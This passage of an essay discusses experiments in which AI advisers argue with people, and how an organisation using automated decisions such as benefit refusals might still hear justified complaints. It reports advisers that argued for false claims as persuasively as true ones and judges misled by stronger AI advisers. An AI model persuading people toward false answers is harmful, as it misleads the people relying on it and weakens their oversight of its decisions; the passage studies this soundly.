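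Carro and colleagues' single adviser didn't make people much less accurate, but that doesn't rule out the danger. The adviser argued for the true claim as often as the false one, so it could have persuaded many people in both directions without changing their average accuracy.

An organisation could try sending people the best argument against its decision along with its reasons. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, some participants read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. The odds they gave the model's original answer then roughly tripled on average, while other participants' odds rose about fivefold. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, though not overall. People who receive both arguments might therefore make more justified complaints, but also more unjustified ones. That could be worthwhile where wrong refusals do a lot of harm, but nobody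 in these studies tried it with real decisions.

People may also trust a system more as it becomes more accurate, and so stop complaining about the errors that remain. This would be sensible, because most suspicions about a very accurate system, like most complaints about it, are likely to be mistaken. But the organisation would then never hear from the few people whose suspicions are correct.

It is conjecture that people complain less about a system with a better record. Recchia and colleagues' participants raised the probability they gave the model's answer from 53% to 81% after talking to it, but all of them had been told the same thing about its accuracy, so the experiment did not test whether a better record earns more trust. Recchia and colleagues also describe earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. Those judges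 were responding to better arguments rather than a better record, since the advisers were wrong half the time. A woman who has lost her income may complain even if the system rarely errs, because the income matters much more to her than the hour it takes to write a letter. A benefits office could test the conjecture by printing its audited error rate on a random half of its refusal letters and counting the justified appeals from each half.
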